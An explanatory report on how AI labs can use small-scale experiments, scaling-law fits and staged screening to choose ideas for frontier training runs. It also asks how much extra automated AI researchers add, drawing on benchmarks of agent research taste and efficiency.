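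A larger experiment can be a better choice than its compute per run suggests, because it may need fewer tuning runs. Going from 4 million to 134 million parameters multiplies the compute per run by 1,024. But if the lab needs only 10 tuning runs instead of 37, total compute rises only about 280-fold.

These amounts of compute are tiny for a frontier lab. At the 32 tokens per parameter that Lourie and colleagues used, a billion-parameter run takes about 2.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly a millionth of the earlier estimate for GPT-4.5. Tuning takes far more compute when each run is large. If each run uses 1% of the compute of a frontier run, ten tuning runs for one idea use 10%. Some ideas barely change the best settings, so the lab can tune once and reuse the result, but it can't always tell in advance which ideas these are.

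### Settling an old question with small models

Lourie and colleagues tested whether small models could help with a real design choice that took researchers nearly three years to settle: where to put a transformer's normalization layers, which keep the numbers passing through the network within a steady range. The original 2017 design put each one after the point where a block's output joins its input, which is called post-norm. In 2018 other researchers moved the layers to the start of each block, called pre-norm, to make training more stable. A 2019 study mostly favoured pre-norm but found post-norm better for translation with plenty of training text. In 2020 a theoretical paper largely settled the question in favour of pre-norm. The advantage of pre-norm is clearest in deep models, which take a lot of compute to test.

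Lourie and colleagues trained pre-norm and post-norm models at 4 million, 34 million and 134 million parameters. For pre-norm, they tried 128 combinations of hyperparameters at each size. Post-norm was harder to tune, so they tried about 512 at each of the two smaller sizes and 128 at the largest. Based on their ratios of compute between model sizes, the whole experiment used about as much compute as 4.6 runs at a billion parameters, nearly all of it on the 134-million-parameter models.

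Before comparing the pre-norm and post-norm designs, they checked whether the method's assumptions held. The spread of losses suggested that the search had come close to the best settings for both designs. Larger pre-norm models were clearly easier to tune, but many post-norm models still ended up at the same mediocre loss. Models with equal loss had similar test scores regardless of design. A law fitted to the two smaller sizes predicted results at the largest size very well for pre-norm and reasonably well for post-norm.

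Lourie and colleagues found that pre-norm performed better than post-norm across the sizes they tested. The prediction for larger models depends on whether the two designs are assumed to have the same irreducible error. If each has its own, the fitted curves cross and post-norm eventually performs better. If both have the same one, pre-norm stays ahead and its advantage grows with compute. The researchers conclude that pre-norm is the better choice, because it performed better where the scaling laws are most reliable and was much easier to tune.

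This result is encouraging, but the test was not very hard because they already knew which design the field had chosen. A lab in 2018 with the same curves would have had to guess which assumption was right. But it would have seen that post-norm was difficult to tune at every size, which is a good reason to avoid it when there will be only one or two frontier runs.

### How far the small-model results extend

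Lourie and colleagues say their small-scale laws extrapolated successfully over about an order of magnitude. Going from 34 million to 268 million parameters increases model size by a factor of eight and compute by a factor of 64. To examine larger extrapolations, they fitted separate laws to different samples of 128 runs per size. The laws agreed near the data but gave very different values for the irreducible error, which makes up most of the predicted loss for a very large model. Lourie and colleagues therefore warn against choosing a method based only on its extrapolated loss.

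If a factor of eight were also the limit for larger models, forecasting the loss of a model with 100 billion parameters would require runs with up to 12.5 billion. A run of that size would use about 1.6% of the full run's compute. The experiments don't test whether the limit is the same for models that large.

The method also covers only changes to the model, not to its training data. It uses loss as a proxy for ability, which Lourie and colleagues expect to work only if every model trains on the same text. A model trained on more computer code might predict web pages less well but write better programs, so its higher loss on web pages would be misleading. The evidence comes from one type of Transformer, one optimizer and one collection of educational web pages. Lourie and colleagues note that sensitivity to hyperparameters might change differently under other rules for adjusting them to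 model size.

### Why other researchers distrust very small models

Lourie and colleagues dispute a common view that scaling laws from models under 100 million parameters are unreliable. One work they cite for that view is *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of 51 papers by Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025). Most of those papers did not report checking their laws in any meaningful way. Li and colleagues also trained their own models, with 12 million to 1 billion parameters. When they fitted a law only to models of up to about 100 million parameters, the predicted best number of tokens per parameter changed greatly.

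Lighter tuning may explain some of this. Li and colleagues took most hyperparameters from common practice and searched widely only over the learning rate. The best rate for their smallest models was four times the best rate for their largest, and when they used one fixed rate for every model, the law they fitted depended heavily on which rate they chose. Dropping the larger models also narrowed the range of sizes from about 80-fold to 8-fold, which would make any fit less certain.

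Their advice on tuning seems to conflict with that of Lourie and colleagues, but the two may be compatible. They recommend a fixed learning rate, or one set by a formula, because searching for the best rate at each size made their fits less stable. They suspect that their search missed the best rate by a different amount at each size, which added noise, but they did not have the compute to test this fully. If they are right, a search over a few options adds noise that a search over hundreds would remove, and a lab without the compute for a thorough search may do better with a simple rule.

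The two groups also measured different things. Lourie and colleagues predicted the loss, while Li and colleagues looked at the best balance between parameters and data. The best balance is much harder to pin down because loss hardly changes near it. If both exponents in the scaling law are 0.3, using twice the best number of tokens per parameter at the same compute raises the part of the loss above E by only about 0.5%. A law can therefore predict loss accurately and still give a poor estimate of the best model size.

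### Different questions have different minimums

Models with a few million parameters may be enough to compare the loss of two designs if the lab tunes both thoroughly and doesn't extrapolate too far.

Skills that appear only in larger models are harder to study. Lourie and colleagues cite earlier work in which as few as 39% of tasks improved predictably with scale. For changes to the model, they suggest relying on loss instead. If models with equal loss have equal skills, a design that reaches every loss with less compute will also reach every skill with less compute, even a skill that no small model has. They checked the link between loss and skill on tasks where small models already do better than guessing, so extending it to skills that appear later is an assumption. This approach doesn't work for choices of training data, and scoring by probability did not solve the problem for the maths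 benchmarks in *DataDecide*.

For training stability, the minimum useful size of an experiment depends on what causes the failures. Suppose training breaks down about once per trillion tokens, whatever the size of the model. A proxy run of 100 billion tokens has only about a 10% chance of showing the problem, but thirty such runs together have a 95% chance, so a lab can make up for small runs by doing more of them. But if the breakdown happens only in models above a certain size, no number of smaller runs will reveal it.

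Reinforcement learning trials need a minimum length as well as a minimum model size, since the early results that Khatri and colleagues left out of their fits were a poor guide to later ones. The model must also succeed sometimes, because training works by reinforcing successful attempts. A small model that makes 16 attempts at each problem will solve about 81% of problems at least once if its success rate on a typical problem is 10% per attempt, but fewer than 2% if that rate is 0.1%. A lab can give the small model easier problems, but it will then be testing the method on problems that a frontier model may already solve every time.

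## Should all the experiments be the same size?

In the examples so far, a lab ran all its experiments at one size. It can often do better by testing many ideas in small runs and retesting only the most promising ones in larger runs. It can also run one idea at several sizes and try to extrapolate the trend to a frontier run.

### Screening small, then retesting large

Suppose the lab from the four-size example has a budget of one frontier run. It spends half testing 500 ideas at 0.1% of a frontier run each, where ρ = 0.5. It spends the other half retesting the best five at 10% each, where ρ = 0.85.

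In the first round, the top five of 500 ideas score an average of 2.62 standard deviations better than the typical idea. With a correlation of 0.5, half of that lead is real, so their average true gain is 1.31τ.

The retest helps the lab choose among the five. Their true gains still vary a lot because the first test was so rough, with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.5²) = 0.87τ. The retest has a correlation of 0.81 with these gains, a bit below 0.85 because the five finalists differ less than the original 500 did. The best of five draws is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the retest adds 0.87 × 0.81 × 1.16 = 0.82τ. In total:

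expected gain = 1.31τ + 0.82τ ≈ 2.1τ

The best single size gave 1.76τ, so two stages improve the result by about a fifth for the same compute. Using only the first half of the budget and adopting that round's winner would give 1.52τ, and using only the second half to test five random ideas at 10% would give 0.99τ.

This calculation assumes that the errors at the two sizes are independent. Scale mismatch would break this assumption if it affected both tests. For example, an idea whose gain fades as models grow will look much too good at 0.1% and still somewhat too good at 10%. Even if the small test repeats every error of the large one and adds more of its own, the expected gain here only falls from 2.13τ to 2.11τ, because the large test has a correlation of 0.85 and so has little error to repeat. The assumption matters more when the second test is less reliable. Retesting fifty ideas at 1%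 would give about 2.2τ with independent errors and 2.1τ with shared ones.

A more serious problem is that the first round rejects ideas that only work in large models, and the lab never retests them. The lab could reserve one of the five retests for an idea that did badly in the first round but that researchers think needs a large model. This would lower the expected gain from ordinary ideas by only about 0.06τ. The lab could also use more than two rounds, as in successive halving, which repeatedly drops the weaker candidates and gives the rest more compute.

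### How much each size counts in a fitted trend

After the retest, the lab has results at two sizes for each finalist. Suppose an idea saves 3% of training compute at 0.1% of the frontier run's size and 2% at 10%. The saving has fallen by half a point for each tenfold increase in size. The frontier run is another ten times larger, so a straight line predicts a saving of 1.5%.

The same prediction equals 1.5 times the result at 10% minus 0.5 times the result at 0.1%, so an error in the larger run grows by half when the lab extends the line. Extending a trend can remove scale mismatch, but it also magnifies noise. This may be why none of the eight methods for extending trends in *DataDecide* beat ranking datasets at a single size. Labs still need trends for other purposes, such as forecasting the loss of a frontier run.

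In an appendix, Lourie and colleagues work out how to divide runs among sizes when the goal is such a forecast. They treat the scaling law as a straight line on a graph of log loss against log size. Fitting a line by least squares makes the forecast a weighted sum of the measured log losses. The weight on each size is its leverage:

h_j = 1/K + (u* − ū)(u_j − ū) / Σ(u_k − ū)²

Here K is the number of sizes, u_j is the logarithm of size j, ū is the average of these logarithms, and u* is the logarithm of the target size. Sizes near the middle of the range have little leverage, and those at the ends have the most.

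With four evenly spaced sizes and a target one step beyond the largest, the leverages are −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. If the measured loss at the largest size is 1% too high, the forecast will be about 1% too high. The same error at the smallest size tilts the line the other way and makes the forecast about 0.5% too low. An error at the second size has no effect. For a target three steps beyond the largest size, the leverages become −1.1, −0.2, 0.7 and 1.6, so errors at either end change the forecast more.

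The straight line is a simplification because it requires knowing the irreducible error, which labs have to estimate. Without it, the true curve bends on this graph, and a run in the middle of the size range can help show the bend even if its leverage is close to zero.

### Dividing runs among four sizes

The main source of error in this calculation is incomplete tuning. The tuning experiments suggested that the gap between the best loss from M random tries and the best achievable loss shrinks as M^(−2/γ), where γ is the effective number of hyperparameters. Doubling M halves this gap when γ = 2 and cuts it to a quarter when γ = 1.

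Write c_j for the compute of one run at size j, and A_j for a constant that sets how large the tuning error is there. The lab wants to minimise

Σ |h_j| × A_j × M_j^(−2/γ_j)

while keeping the total compute, Σ M_j × c_j, within its budget. This sum is an upper limit on the error in the forecast. Incomplete tuning always makes the measured loss too high, so errors at sizes with negative leverage partly cancel the others.

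At the best division, one more unit of compute reduces the error by the same amount at every size. Otherwise the lab could improve the forecast by moving compute from one size to another. Calling that common amount λ, the best number of runs is:

M_j = (2 × |h_j| × A_j / (γ_j × λ × c_j))^(γ_j/(γ_j + 2))

The lab then finds the value of λ that makes the total compute match its budget.

Lourie and colleagues illustrate this with four sizes, each requiring four times as much compute per run as the size below. They assume that γ is 2 at the two smaller sizes and 1 at the two larger ones. If A is 1 at every size, the formula gives √(0.5/λ) runs at the smallest size, the cube root of 1/(16λ) at the third and the cube root of 1/(32λ) at the largest. The second size has no leverage, so it gets a single run to anchor the fit. The table gives the results for two budgets, measured in runs at the smallest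 size.

| Compute per run | Leverage | γ | Runs with a budget of 1,000 | Share of compute | Runs with a budget of 10,000 | Share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | 2 | 132 | 13% | 3,019 | 30% |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 | under 1% | 1 | under 1% |
| 16 | 0.5 | 1 | 13 | 21% | 104 | 17% |
| 64 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 66% | 83 | 53% |

With the smaller budget, the lab should run 132 of the smallest models but spend two-thirds of its compute on ten of the largest. The limit on the error would be about three times as high if the lab instead ran about twelve models at each size, and more than four times as high if it split its compute equally among the sizes.

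The best shares change with the budget, which is easy to miss because the appendix also gives a shortened formula that leaves out λ. It works if γ is the same at every size. In this example, the full formula raises 1/λ to the power of 1/2 at the smallest size and 1/3 at the larger ones, so λ does not cancel. The shortened formula would give the smallest size only twice as many runs as the largest at any budget. The correct ratio is about 13 to 1 with the smaller budget and 36 to 1 with the larger one. The step-by-step instructions at the end of the appendix keep λ.

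The appendix is also inconsistent with the main text about compute. It assumes that a run's compute is proportional to the number of parameters, so a run that takes four times the compute trains a model four times as large. In the main text, training data grows with the model, so compute is proportional to the square of model size. In that case, each of the four sizes in the table would be only double the one before. If each model were four times as large as the one before, each run would take sixteen times as much compute as a run at the previous size. A lab with enough compute for ten runs at the largest size would then use about 87% of its compute there, and should run about 1,050 of the smallest models.

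Lourie and colleagues have not yet tested this plan. The formula for tuning error leaves out run-to-run noise, so the thousands of small runs in the larger budget would probably help less than it predicts. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2025) supports the general idea of a trade-off. It finds that larger models are usually more useful for estimating a scaling law, but that training a larger number of smaller models can be better because it reduces the variance of the estimate.

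### Choosing each run after seeing the last

A lab has to guess γ and the shape of the trend before it can divide its runs this way. It could instead use the result of each run to decide what to run next. *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) points out that researchers usually train every candidate model to completion when estimating a scaling law, even though many of these runs add little information.

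*Spend Less, Fit Better* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called SL² for choosing runs as results come in. The lab starts with a list of possible runs, the compute each would take, a formula for the scaling law and a set of large runs whose results it wants to predict. The method first picks some of the runs that take the least compute, about 2.5 for each unknown number in the formula. It then fits the formula from 64 starting points, because several quite different curves may match the small runs equally well.

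For each remaining run, SL² estimates how much the result would reduce uncertainty about the large runs. That uncertainty comes from the margin of error around each plausible curve and from differences between the curves' predictions. SL² divides the expected reduction by the run's compute raised to the power of 0.4 and picks the run with the highest score. A run that takes ten times as much compute needs an expected reduction about 2.5 times as large to get the same score. SL² refits the curves after each new result.

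Li, Li and colleagues tested SL² on 65 scaling-law problems in eight groups, using R² to measure how well the fitted curves predicted the large runs. An R² of 1 means the predictions were perfect, and 0 means they were no better than always guessing the average. SL² could use 10% of the compute needed for the full list in six of the groups, and 50% in the other two, where the runs needed similar amounts.

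With these budgets, SL² reached an average R² of 0.79 across the eight groups. Always choosing the run that needed the least compute gave an average of about 0.29, and choosing at random gave 0.34. Fitting every run on the list gave about 0.71. Using all the data can be worse because the formulas are never exactly right, and many small runs can pull the curve away from the behaviour of large ones. Fitting only the half of the list that needed more compute gave 0.61, which was better than the 0.32 from the other half but still worse than fitting every run.

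Most of the benefit seems to come from choosing runs that are informative about the target, rather than from the details of SL². An older method, V-optimal design, chooses runs this way using only the single best-fitting curve, and it averaged about 0.77. Neither method was always reliable. On problems about learning rate and batch size, SL² reached only 0.22, and with 1% of the compute it often did worse than guessing the average.

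The researchers warn that SL² may fail if performance changes abruptly at a size that the small runs don't reach. SL² also looks only one run ahead. Each run has to finish before the method can choose the next, so a lab with thousands of chips would need a version that picks many runs at once.

### When AI agents choose the runs

*SLDBench v2* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI agents (systems that work through a task on their own using software tools) on a harder version of this problem, in which they had to choose the formula as well as the runs. The agents bought results from a catalogue of real experiments, with the charge for each set mostly by its training compute. They then had to predict the results of larger runs that they could not buy. Each agent tried each of the 30 tasks three times.

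When the agents received all the results for free, their median R² was between 0.72 and 0.75. When they had to choose what to buy, it was between 0.24 and 0.57. They lost accuracy because they bought mostly cheap runs and often missed the ones they needed to predict larger models. Having to ask for the data didn't cause the drop, since agents that bought the whole catalogue did about as well as when they got it for free.

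In one task, DeepSeek V4 Pro ran eight experiments on each of four types of image model to learn how error falls with more training data. It ran only two small experiments on each of 14 other types and assumed that their error would fall at the same rate. Its predictions had an R² of −10.8, far worse than guessing the average, and those 14 types accounted for 96% of the squared error. A few larger runs could have shown that the assumption was wrong.

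Meng and colleagues also tested simple rules for choosing runs, using a standard scaling law. With 2% of the compute for the full catalogue, choosing the lowest-compute runs of every type gave a median R² of −1.46. Choosing both low-compute and high-compute runs of each type raised it to about zero. This fits the leverage calculation, in which the sizes at the two ends of the range matter most.

Spending more did not guarantee good predictions. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest median R², 0.57, and spent a median of 4% of the catalogue's total price, while GPT-5.6 Sol spent 35% and reached 0.51. That gap is too small to rank the two, because results varied widely when the same agent repeated a task. The tasks are also harder than usual, since Meng and colleagues kept only those where a standard scaling law predicted poorly.

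### Testing one change at five sizes

In *Exploiting Feature-invariant Scaling Laws for Efficient A/B Experimentation in Recommendation Systems*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) used trends across smaller runs to decide whether a change would improve a full-scale model. They tested more than 40 changes to models that recommend items such as films. For each change, they trained models at 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of full scale, then fitted a curve to the loss to predict the loss at full scale. They counted a change as useful if the prediction gave it at least a 90% chance of lowering the loss by more than 1%.

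If the model and its training data both shrink by the stated factor, a run at half scale takes a quarter of the compute of a full run. The five runs together take:

0.1² + 0.2² + 0.3² + 0.4² + 0.5² = 0.55 full runs

The saving depends on shrinking both the model and the amount of data. Elsewhere, Chen and colleagues define scale as model size multiplied by data, and by that definition the five runs together would use 1.5 times the compute of a full run. They would also use 1.5 times the compute if only the amount of data changed, as in Chen and colleagues' tests with language models.

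In one test, adding film genres to the prompts of a Llama model made its recommendations worse with little training data but better with the full amount. The fitted curves correctly predicted this reversal, and they also predicted that adding genres would hurt a Qwen model. For a much smaller Qwen model, however, the results with genres did not follow the expected curve at all, so the method could not be trusted there.

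Chen and colleagues report that as they added runs, the estimated chance of a useful gain generally rose towards 100% for changes that helped and fell towards zero for those that hurt. Nearly all the fits had an R² above 0.97, but a curve that fits this closely can still miss the full-scale result by 1%, the size of gain they were looking for.

By the leverage formula, noise in the five runs makes the full-scale prediction about 1.15 times as noisy as a single full run. The lab saves a little under half the compute, but its answer is slightly noisier and also depends on the curve having the right shape. The largest of the five runs uses a quarter of the full compute, so the extrapolation is shorter than most of those in *DataDecide*.

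At 0.55 full runs per idea, the method uses too much compute for a first round of screening. A budget of ten frontier runs would cover only 18 ideas, and even with perfect predictions, the expected gain from the best of them would be 1.82τ. In the earlier example, the same budget gave 2.27τ when the lab tested a thousand ideas once each at 1% of full compute. Five-size tests make more sense for the few ideas left after screening, especially when researchers suspect that a gain will shrink or reverse in larger models.

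## When does another automated researcher add almost nothing?

So far, the number of tests has depended only on compute. A lab also needs researchers, but it can copy automated ones far faster than it can buy chips. Another researcher is then useful only if the lab has compute left for more tests, or if the researcher can improve the tests already planned.

### When the useful tests run out

Suppose L researchers share a budget of C and each tests one idea. Let s_min be the smallest informative experiment size, below which results are almost no guide to a frontier run. The budget allows at most C/s_min useful tests. Once L exceeds that number, another researcher has nothing useful to run.

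In an earlier example, the transfer correlation was zero for runs smaller than 0.1% of a frontier run and 0.8 for runs of that size or larger. With a budget of one frontier run, C/s_min is 1,000.

| Researchers | Equal share of compute | Expected gain with equal shares | Expected gain if tests never go below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1.23 τ | 1.23 τ |
| 100 | 1% | 2.01 τ | 2.01 τ |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 2.59 τ | 2.59 τ |
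| 2,000 | 0.05% | 0 | 2.59 τ |

The second thousand researchers add nothing if they wait in a queue, and they ruin everyone's experiments if the lab insists on equal shares. Most of the benefit comes much earlier. Going from 10 researchers to 20 adds about 0.026τ per new researcher, while going from 500 to 1,000 adds about 0.0003τ each.

If the correlation falls gradually as experiments shrink, extra researchers can stop helping while their tests are still informative. Going from 100 tests to 200 at half the size raises m(n) from 2.51 to 2.75, so it helps only if ρ falls by less than about 9%. In the original four-size example, ρ is 0.70 at 1% of a frontier run and 0.50 at 0.1%. If it falls by the same amount with each halving in between, it is 0.64 at 0.5%, a drop of just under 9%. The second hundred researchers therefore add almost nothing, even though each runs a fairly good test. Going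 from 1,000 tests to 2,000 helps only if ρ falls by less than about 6%.

The pattern is different if the lab can combine winning ideas. In the earlier example, where the average idea is harmful and each test uses 0.1% of a frontier run, every test adds about 0.004τ on average, whether it is the tenth or the thousandth. The total gain grows in proportion to the number of researchers until the compute runs out, then stops growing.

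### More ideas for the same tests

A lab without the compute to run more tests can still ask extra researchers for ideas and use the tests it can run on the most promising ones. Whether this helps depends on how well the lab can judge an idea before testing it.

Suppose the lab can run 1,000 tests with ρ = 0.5, and its judgement of an idea before testing has a correlation of 0.3 with the true gain. If it has 10,000 ideas, it tests the tenth it rates highest. It rates these an average of 1.76 standard deviations above the mean, so their average true gain is 0.3 × 1.76τ = 0.53τ. Choosing the best of them by testing adds 1.51τ, slightly less than the 1.62τ it would add with 1,000 randomly chosen ideas, because the shortlisted ideas differ less from each other. The total is 2.04τ.

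| Correlation of judgement with true gain | 1,000 ideas | 10,000 ideas | 100,000 ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.62 τ | 1.62 τ | 1.62 τ |
| 0.1 | 1.62 τ | 1.78 τ | 1.87 τ |
| 0.3 | 1.62 τ | 2.04 τ | 2.30 τ |
| 0.5 | 1.62 τ | 2.20 τ | 2.62 τ |

If the lab has no judgement about which ideas are good, the extra ideas are worthless because it can only pick a thousand at random to test. But even rough judgement can replace a lot of compute. Testing all 10,000 ideas and choosing by the results alone would take ten times the budget and give 1.93τ, less than the lab gets with a judgement of 0.3 and the original thousand tests.

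Judgement matters even more if the lab can combine winners and the average idea is harmful. Shortlisting 1,000 ideas from 10,000 would then raise the total expected gain from 4.2τ to about 38τ, because the lab would find about 155 ideas worth adopting instead of 23. The gains from 155 ideas would never fully add up in a real model, but avoiding tests of bad ideas is clearly valuable.

Extra researchers can also improve the tests. If they find a way of scoring small models that raises ρ from 0.50 to 0.55, the expected gain from a single winner rises by 10%. If they instead speed up the code so that each test takes 10% less compute, the lab can run about 110 more tests, but the gain rises by less than 1%.

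### Copies that have the same ideas

These calculations assume that every idea is independent of the others, which is a strong assumption for copies of one AI model. Let r be the correlation between the true gains of any two ideas. Each gain then has a part that all the ideas share and a part of its own:

true gain = τ × (√r × shared part + √(1 − r) × own part)

The shared part is the same for every idea, so choosing among them can improve only the other part. The gain from choosing therefore shrinks to √(1 − r) times what it would be with no shared part.

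With perfect tests, the best of nine independent ideas has an expected gain of 1.49τ. If r = 0.5, this falls to 1.05τ, about what the best of four independent ideas would give. If r = 0.9, it falls to 0.47τ, less than the best of two independent ideas would give. Correlation reduces the effective number of ideas by a larger proportion in large groups. With r = 0.5, the best of a thousand ideas has a lower expected gain than the best of 60 independent ones.

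When tests are imperfect, correlation between ideas can reduce the gain by more than the factor √(1 − r), because similar ideas are harder to tell apart. For a thousand ideas tested at ρ = 0.5, a shared correlation of 0.5 lowers the gain from 1.62τ to 1.15τ according to that factor, but to 0.87τ if each test's error is independent.

Agents seem to repeat themselves. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) took five papers from 2025 conferences, removed each paper's new method from its code, and asked agents to beat the methods that were left. For a task about teaching a model new categories without making it forget old ones, the paper examined more than 20 separate runs. In every run, the agent proposed the same basic recipe of training small add-on modules and penalising changes to important weights, though the methods had different names. The instructions encouraged the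 agents to search the literature for other approaches, but they rarely did.

Letting agents read each other's results may not be enough to prevent this. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had teams of nine agents, based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. The agents shared their findings on a forum and could download each other's code. When they were free to choose their own directions, they soon settled on a few approaches, such as training the strong model on its own predictions. A second team, whose agents were each assigned a different starting direction, improved faster and finished with a better result.

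Wen, Qiu and colleagues also tried having Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, which led to much worse results. The ideas clustered around a few approaches, and many that sounded sensible failed in practice. Agents that had committed to an idea kept using compute on it after the first bad results, when they would otherwise have tried something else. A lab that asks its copies for 100,000 ideas may therefore gain much less than the figure in the table, because r could be high and the judgement poor.

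Exact duplicates are less wasteful if run-to-run noise is the main problem, as at the noisy lab in an earlier example. But they help only if someone notices the repeats and averages their results. Otherwise the copy with the luckiest run will appear to have the best idea.

### How well models choose their experiments

Research taste is skill at choosing which experiments to run and drawing conclusions from them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared the research taste of 20 AI models with that of human experts. Its eight tasks include selecting pretraining data, fine-tuning models and predicting human preferences.

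The model under test describes experiments in words, and a separate agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code and reports the results. This separates the choice of experiments from programming ability. Each run has 40 hours of computing time on one H100 chip and must finish within 120 hours. The 24 human experts worked under the same limits with the same coding agent. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline.

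The main measure is the compute multiplier. If the expert needs 40 chip-hours to reach a score and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide mainly because results differed greatly between tasks. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

Opus 5.5 needed less than half the compute to match the experts, but its final scores were only 1.14 times as good as theirs. The selection model has the same diminishing returns. In the four-size example, 2.3 times the budget raises the expected gain by about 11%. A second copy of Opus 5.5 would have the same taste as the first, so adding copies does not raise the multiplier.

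Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether models can predict an experiment's score from its description and the results of earlier experiments, which is close to the prior judgement in the table of ideas. They measured errors relative to how much scores usually changed from one experiment to the next. Guessing that the score would not change gave an average error of 0.61, and noise alone would give at least 0.21. Recent models have closed about half of the gap between those two figures. This suggests the models have some ability to judge an experiment in advance, but an average error cannot be converted into a correlation with gains in a frontier run.

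The strongest experts began by measuring run-to-run noise and ignored any single improvement smaller than it, but Fable 5.1, another leading Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the AI-written solutions by originality, and none contained a structural component new to the literature. Neither did any of the human solutions, so this may reflect the tasks as much as the models. Still, copies that all draw on the same published methods will tend to propose related ideas.

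### Why the multiplier may not apply to frontier runs

A researcher in *TasteVal* never has to predict the result of a much larger run, so an AI researcher could be excellent at its tasks and still trust small runs too much. In a sample task that Jaffe and Sherburn published but did not use, the researcher selects 500 million tokens of text to train a model with 33.5 million parameters. Training that model takes about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the researcher can train it many times at full size within the 40 hours. A frontier lab cannot repeat its full-size runs this way. If the chip runs at a quarter of its peak speed, the full 40 hours provide about 5 million times less compute than the earlier estimate for GPT-4.5.

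The tasks are also easy to check. Scoring usually takes less than ten minutes, has little noise, and uses data similar to the final test. At a frontier lab, researchers learn the true score only after the frontier run. Jaffe and Sherburn made four tasks harder by hiding how they would score the solutions. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The human experts had been able to see the scoring, so the lower figures probably understate how the models would compare with people who couldn't.

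Finally, each researcher has one chip and runs one experiment at a time. A multiplier of 2 means getting the same result in half the time on the same chip, but not necessarily with half as many chips. A longer run gives a researcher more chances to learn from one result before choosing the next experiment, whereas a larger cluster only allows more experiments in each round. Jaffe and Sherburn think the multiplier for parallel compute is probably growing faster than the one they measured, but they did not test this. They also never had several researchers compete for the same chip.

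### How many researchers a frontier lab could keep busy

Opus 5.5 proposed about 24 experiments in each run, and the median run across all the models lasted 48 hours. That is about 12 experiments a day. If a frontier lab has enough compute each year for ten frontier training runs, close to the rough upper estimate for OpenAI in 2024, the number of agents needed to use all of it depends mostly on how small an experiment can be and still be informative.

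| Smallest informative size | Useful tests a year | Tests a day | Agents needed at 12 tests a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of a frontier run | 1,000 | 2.7 | fewer than 1 |
| 0.01% | 100,000 | 274 | 23 |
| 0.0001% | 10 million | 27,400 | about 2,300 |

If the frontier run were the size of GPT-4.5, an experiment in the bottom row would train a model with about a billion parameters. Even at that size, a few thousand agents could use the whole budget. The number needed might be lower, because the agents in *TasteVal* spent most of their time waiting for one chip, or higher, because large experiments need more engineering.

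More agents than this would have to help by thinking, and thinking also uses chips. If each researcher uses compute k for its own tokens and s for its experiment, a lab with total compute T can support only

L = T / (s + k)

researchers who each run one test. An average Opus 5.5 run in *TasteVal* cost $282, of which about $100 was for 40 hours on the chip. The other $180 or so paid for tokens, including those of the coding agent. If a lab had to take this from the same budget at the same prices, barely a third of the money would go to experiments.

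Tokens make up a much smaller share of the cost of larger experiments. They cost roughly $7.60 per experiment, whereas an experiment at a millionth of a $400 million frontier run costs $400. Spending $10 of thinking on each of 100,000 ideas would cost $1 million, or 0.25% of the cost of that frontier run. In the table of ideas, this could raise the expected gain from 1.62τ to 2.30τ if the ideas were independent and the judgement had a correlation of 0.3. The lab should therefore let its agents think at length before they use many chips, even though thinking and experiments share one budget.

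Thinking longer seemed to help in *TasteVal*. Opus 5.0 had multipliers of 0.58, 0.97 and 1.29 at low, medium and maximum reasoning effort. Jaffe and Sherburn then made it keep thinking while an experiment ran, until it had written at least 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. On the six tasks compared, this multiplied its efficiency by a further 1.38, with an interval from 0.86 to 2.18, so the true effect could be zero. It also raised the total cost by 53%. Running everything 38% longer on one chip would have been a cheaper but slower way to get the same gain. None of these tokens counted towards the 40-hour limit, so the results do not show how best to split a shared budget between thinking and experiments.

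### What happens with more agents, more time or faster chips

To measure the value of another researcher directly, one would give teams of 1, 10 and 100 agents the same pool of chips and compare their results. The published experiments vary other factors instead.

The nine-agent team at Anthropic is the clearest success for parallel research. Wen, Qiu and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct labels. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and closed 23% of the gap. The team of agents with assigned directions closed 97% within five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000 of compute and model use. But each agent worked in its own sandbox, and the agents didn't have to divide a fixed budget. The team without assigned directions also had nine agents, so comparing the two teams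 shows the value of spreading agents across different directions but doesn't show what a tenth agent would add.

METR's older comparison of agents and people, *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues), also gave every attempt its own machine, with one to six H100 chips. It tested human experts and AI models from 2024 on seven research engineering problems. When both had two hours in total, the best agents scored four times as high as the humans. With eight hours, the humans were narrowly ahead. With 32 hours split across separate attempts, counting only the best one, the humans scored twice as high as the agents.

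The 32-hour comparison resembles hiring more researchers, except that each one also adds compute. The humans may have led because different people try different things, while repeated attempts by the same model are more alike, or because people made better use of a long attempt. The agents submitted new solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts, but most did not improve on the starting solution they were given.

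Extra time barely helped the agents in *ResearchGym*. Garikaparthi and colleagues gave each run one chip, so the agents never shared compute. The GPT-5 agents usually stopped improving after about nine hours. When the researchers gave the best run on each task another 12 hours and another $10 of tokens, the results did not improve. The agents mostly retried failed code and repeated similar experiments.

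The agents also failed to benefit from running several jobs at once. One agent started three training runs, saw empty logs, assumed the runs had failed and cancelled them all after 52 minutes. Agents that could manage parallel jobs averaged 13% of the original papers' scores, compared with 39% for the standard version, and many produced no valid result. Even when Garikaparthi and colleagues described the winning idea to the agents, the agents could not match the papers' results. Better engineering would have helped these agents more than extra ideas or chips.

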